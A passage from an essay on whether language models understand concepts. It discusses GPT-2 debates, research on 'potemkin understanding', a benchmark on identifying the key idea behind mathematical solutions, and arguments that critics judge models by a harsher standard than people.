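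He also described GPT-2's limits. When asked what "decapitated" meant, it usually gave answers about cutting or killing, but only one of the answers he listed mentioned a head. It was worse than chance at preferring sensible sentences to similar ones with the opposite meaning, such as "People don't need to use their air conditioner on a hot day."

One commenter replied that in people these tests correlate strongly with the ability to reason with a concept, but that the correlation doesn't seem to hold for AI. The commenter's example was a GPT-2 sentence that supported recycling because it doesn't improve the environment, "and that's why we are against recycling."

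A likelihood ratio makes the objection clearer. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of people who understand a concept can define it, and only 5% of those who don't. A correct definition then favours understanding by 19 to 1. But a model that has read thousands of definitions might give a correct one 80% of the time without understanding the concept, which lowers the ratio to about 1.2 to 1. A correct definition from a model can therefore be almost no evidence of understanding, even when the same definition from a student would be strong evidence.

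Another commenter thought that understanding would require GPT-2 to know why it held a belief, not just to have one that helped it predict text. The two sides eventually agreed that they had similar views of what GPT-2 could do but were using the word "understand" differently.

### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turned the first commenter's objection into a theory and an experiment. An exam can test a concept with a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who wrongly thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a keystone if nobody with one of the usual human misunderstandings could answer all of them correctly. A model has potemkin understanding,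 named after the fake villages, if it answers every question in a keystone correctly but has the concept wrong.

Quus is an extreme example. A few small sums are a good test for children because no child mistakes addition for quus. A model that did would pass the same test without understanding addition.

To look for potemkins, the team asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, then had them use the concepts in three ways. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the time at producing an example and equally often at editing one. For judging whether something was an example, the reported failure rate was 0.55 on a scale where 1 is as bad as guessing, so they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that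 did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not.

The team also had models produce an example or a non-example and then judge it in a separate query. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but OpenAI's o3-mini did so less than 2% of the time, so not all language models were this inconsistent.

These results show that a model's ability to define a concept correctly is a poor guide to what it can do with that concept. They are weaker evidence that people wouldn't fail in the same way, because the team did not give people the same tasks and relied on examples to argue that people would succeed. Plenty of people can define a Shakespearean sonnet but couldn't write one in correct metre. In another published example, Claude worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected this correct answer when asked to check it. Many people who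 know what a cousin is would make the same mistake. The models are also all several generations old.

### Knowing why a solution works

A newer test comes closer to measuring whether a model knows why its answer is right. *The Missing Primitive* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) defines a primitive as the key observation that explains why a mathematical problem can be solved. For example, the primitive for adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 is that they form 50 pairs that each total 101. The team prepared 182 difficult problems and tested 12 models on four tasks. The table shows the percentage of problems on which each of four models succeeded.

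| Model | Finds the key idea from the problem | Solves the problem | Finds the key idea in a solution | Solves the problem when given the key idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82.4 | 67.0 | 100.0 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 59.3 | 50.5 | 97.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24.7 | 52.7 | 92.3 | 78.6 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 7.1 | 13.2 | 48.9 | 32.4 |

GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.6-27B solved about the same number of problems, but GPT-5.4-mini was more than twice as likely to identify the key idea in advance. A benchmark that counted only correct answers would not have shown this difference.

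When Xing and colleagues examined the problems that Qwen3.6-27B solved after failing to state the idea, they found that the idea usually appeared in its reasoning, typically about a quarter of the way through. The model's low score for stating the idea therefore suggests that it needs to work on a problem before it finds the idea, and people also often find the key to a problem by trying things. The score does not show that the model often solves problems without grasping them.

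GPT-5.4's scores for key ideas may be slightly inflated. The same model drafted each official key idea before three mathematically trained experts reviewed it, so the wording and choice of idea may suit it. Finding the idea in a finished solution may also require little more than summarizing it well. But neither possibility easily explains the large gap between Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4-mini, and the test does separate two things that are easy to confuse.

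### The charge of a double standard

People also use shortcuts, make slips and give inaccurate accounts of how they reach their answers. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers often judge models more harshly for the same things. When a person fails a test, psychologists ask whether nerves or a confusing question could have hidden a real competence. With models, researchers mostly use the distinction between performance and competence to discount successes. The primatologist Frans de Waal called the corresponding mistake about animals "anthropodenial", and *Agentic Large Language Models* applies the term to AI.

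Sometimes people and models are tested under unequal conditions. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in complicated nested sentences. Only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

Critics can also compare models with an idealised person. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against ignoring people's mistakes while expecting near-perfect scores from a model before crediting it with human-like competence. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short questions about everyday events. In one, soup is on a table, someone turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. It gets colder, because it isn't on the stove, but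 people often got this wrong. People averaged 71% across all the questions, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for DeepSeek-R1. In a second group of 70 people, those who got a question wrong tended to get it wrong again later, so inattention was not the main cause.

Studdiford and Lupyan also cite an experiment in which people who could correctly state the rule for even numbers sometimes judged 798 to be odd. On those occasions, they can't have been using the rule they stated. Similarly, Claude described carrying a 1 when it had added 36 and 59 in another way. If giving a false account of one's own method ruled out understanding, many adults would not understand even numbers.

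Several common arguments that models lack understanding therefore apply a double standard. A model may use shortcuts, make occasional slips or misdescribe its method, but this does not show that it lacks understanding unless we would conclude the same about people who do these things.

It is less successful against evidence about the pattern of errors. People misjudge 798, but few would count four times as many items separated by commas as by section signs. Beckmann and Queloz also think that people have a distinctive ability to notice when a shortcut is failing and fall back on a principle. Someone who has called 798 odd will presumably correct this when reminded to look at the last digit. Models can do some of this in reasoning mode, so the difference may be one of degree. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) overstates the difference in claiming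 that language models can't suspend judgement because they must always produce an output, since that output can be a statement that the model doesn't know.

The charge also gives no reason to think that models understand. If people and models make the same mistakes for the same reasons, people may understand less than they think.

### Degrees of understanding

People speak of understanding something a little, fairly well or completely. A pupil who can add but can't explain carrying understands addition less well than one who can do both. All the accounts except the contact account easily allow for such degrees, since a system can use an idea more or less flexibly, rely on a principle for more or fewer of its answers, and explain more or less of what it does. Contact with the world can also be partial, as with a person who knows a war only from books.

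Understanding can come in degrees without developing in stages. In Xing and colleagues' results, Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters solved 26%, 38% and 48% of the problems and found the key idea in advance for 7%, 13% and 29%. Both abilities improved with size, the second proportionally much faster, but neither shows an obvious point at which understanding began. Three models are too few to rule out a jump at some size between those tested.

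A model that reaches a higher tier in Beckmann and Queloz's three-tier account still operates at the lower tiers too, although the tiers resemble stages. They describe a "motley mix" in which principles, memorised answers and shallow heuristics operate side by side and sometimes interfere with one another. Near the end of a game, Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its internal representation of the board and more on simple shortcuts. A model can therefore be in different tiers on different questions, or even on different moves of one game.

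The tiers also don't have to come in order. The circular network has a general principle for addition but no concept of numbers as quantities, which a three-year-old who can hand over two lemons already has, without knowing any general principle. Each understands something about numbers that the other does not, so they can't be ranked on a single scale.
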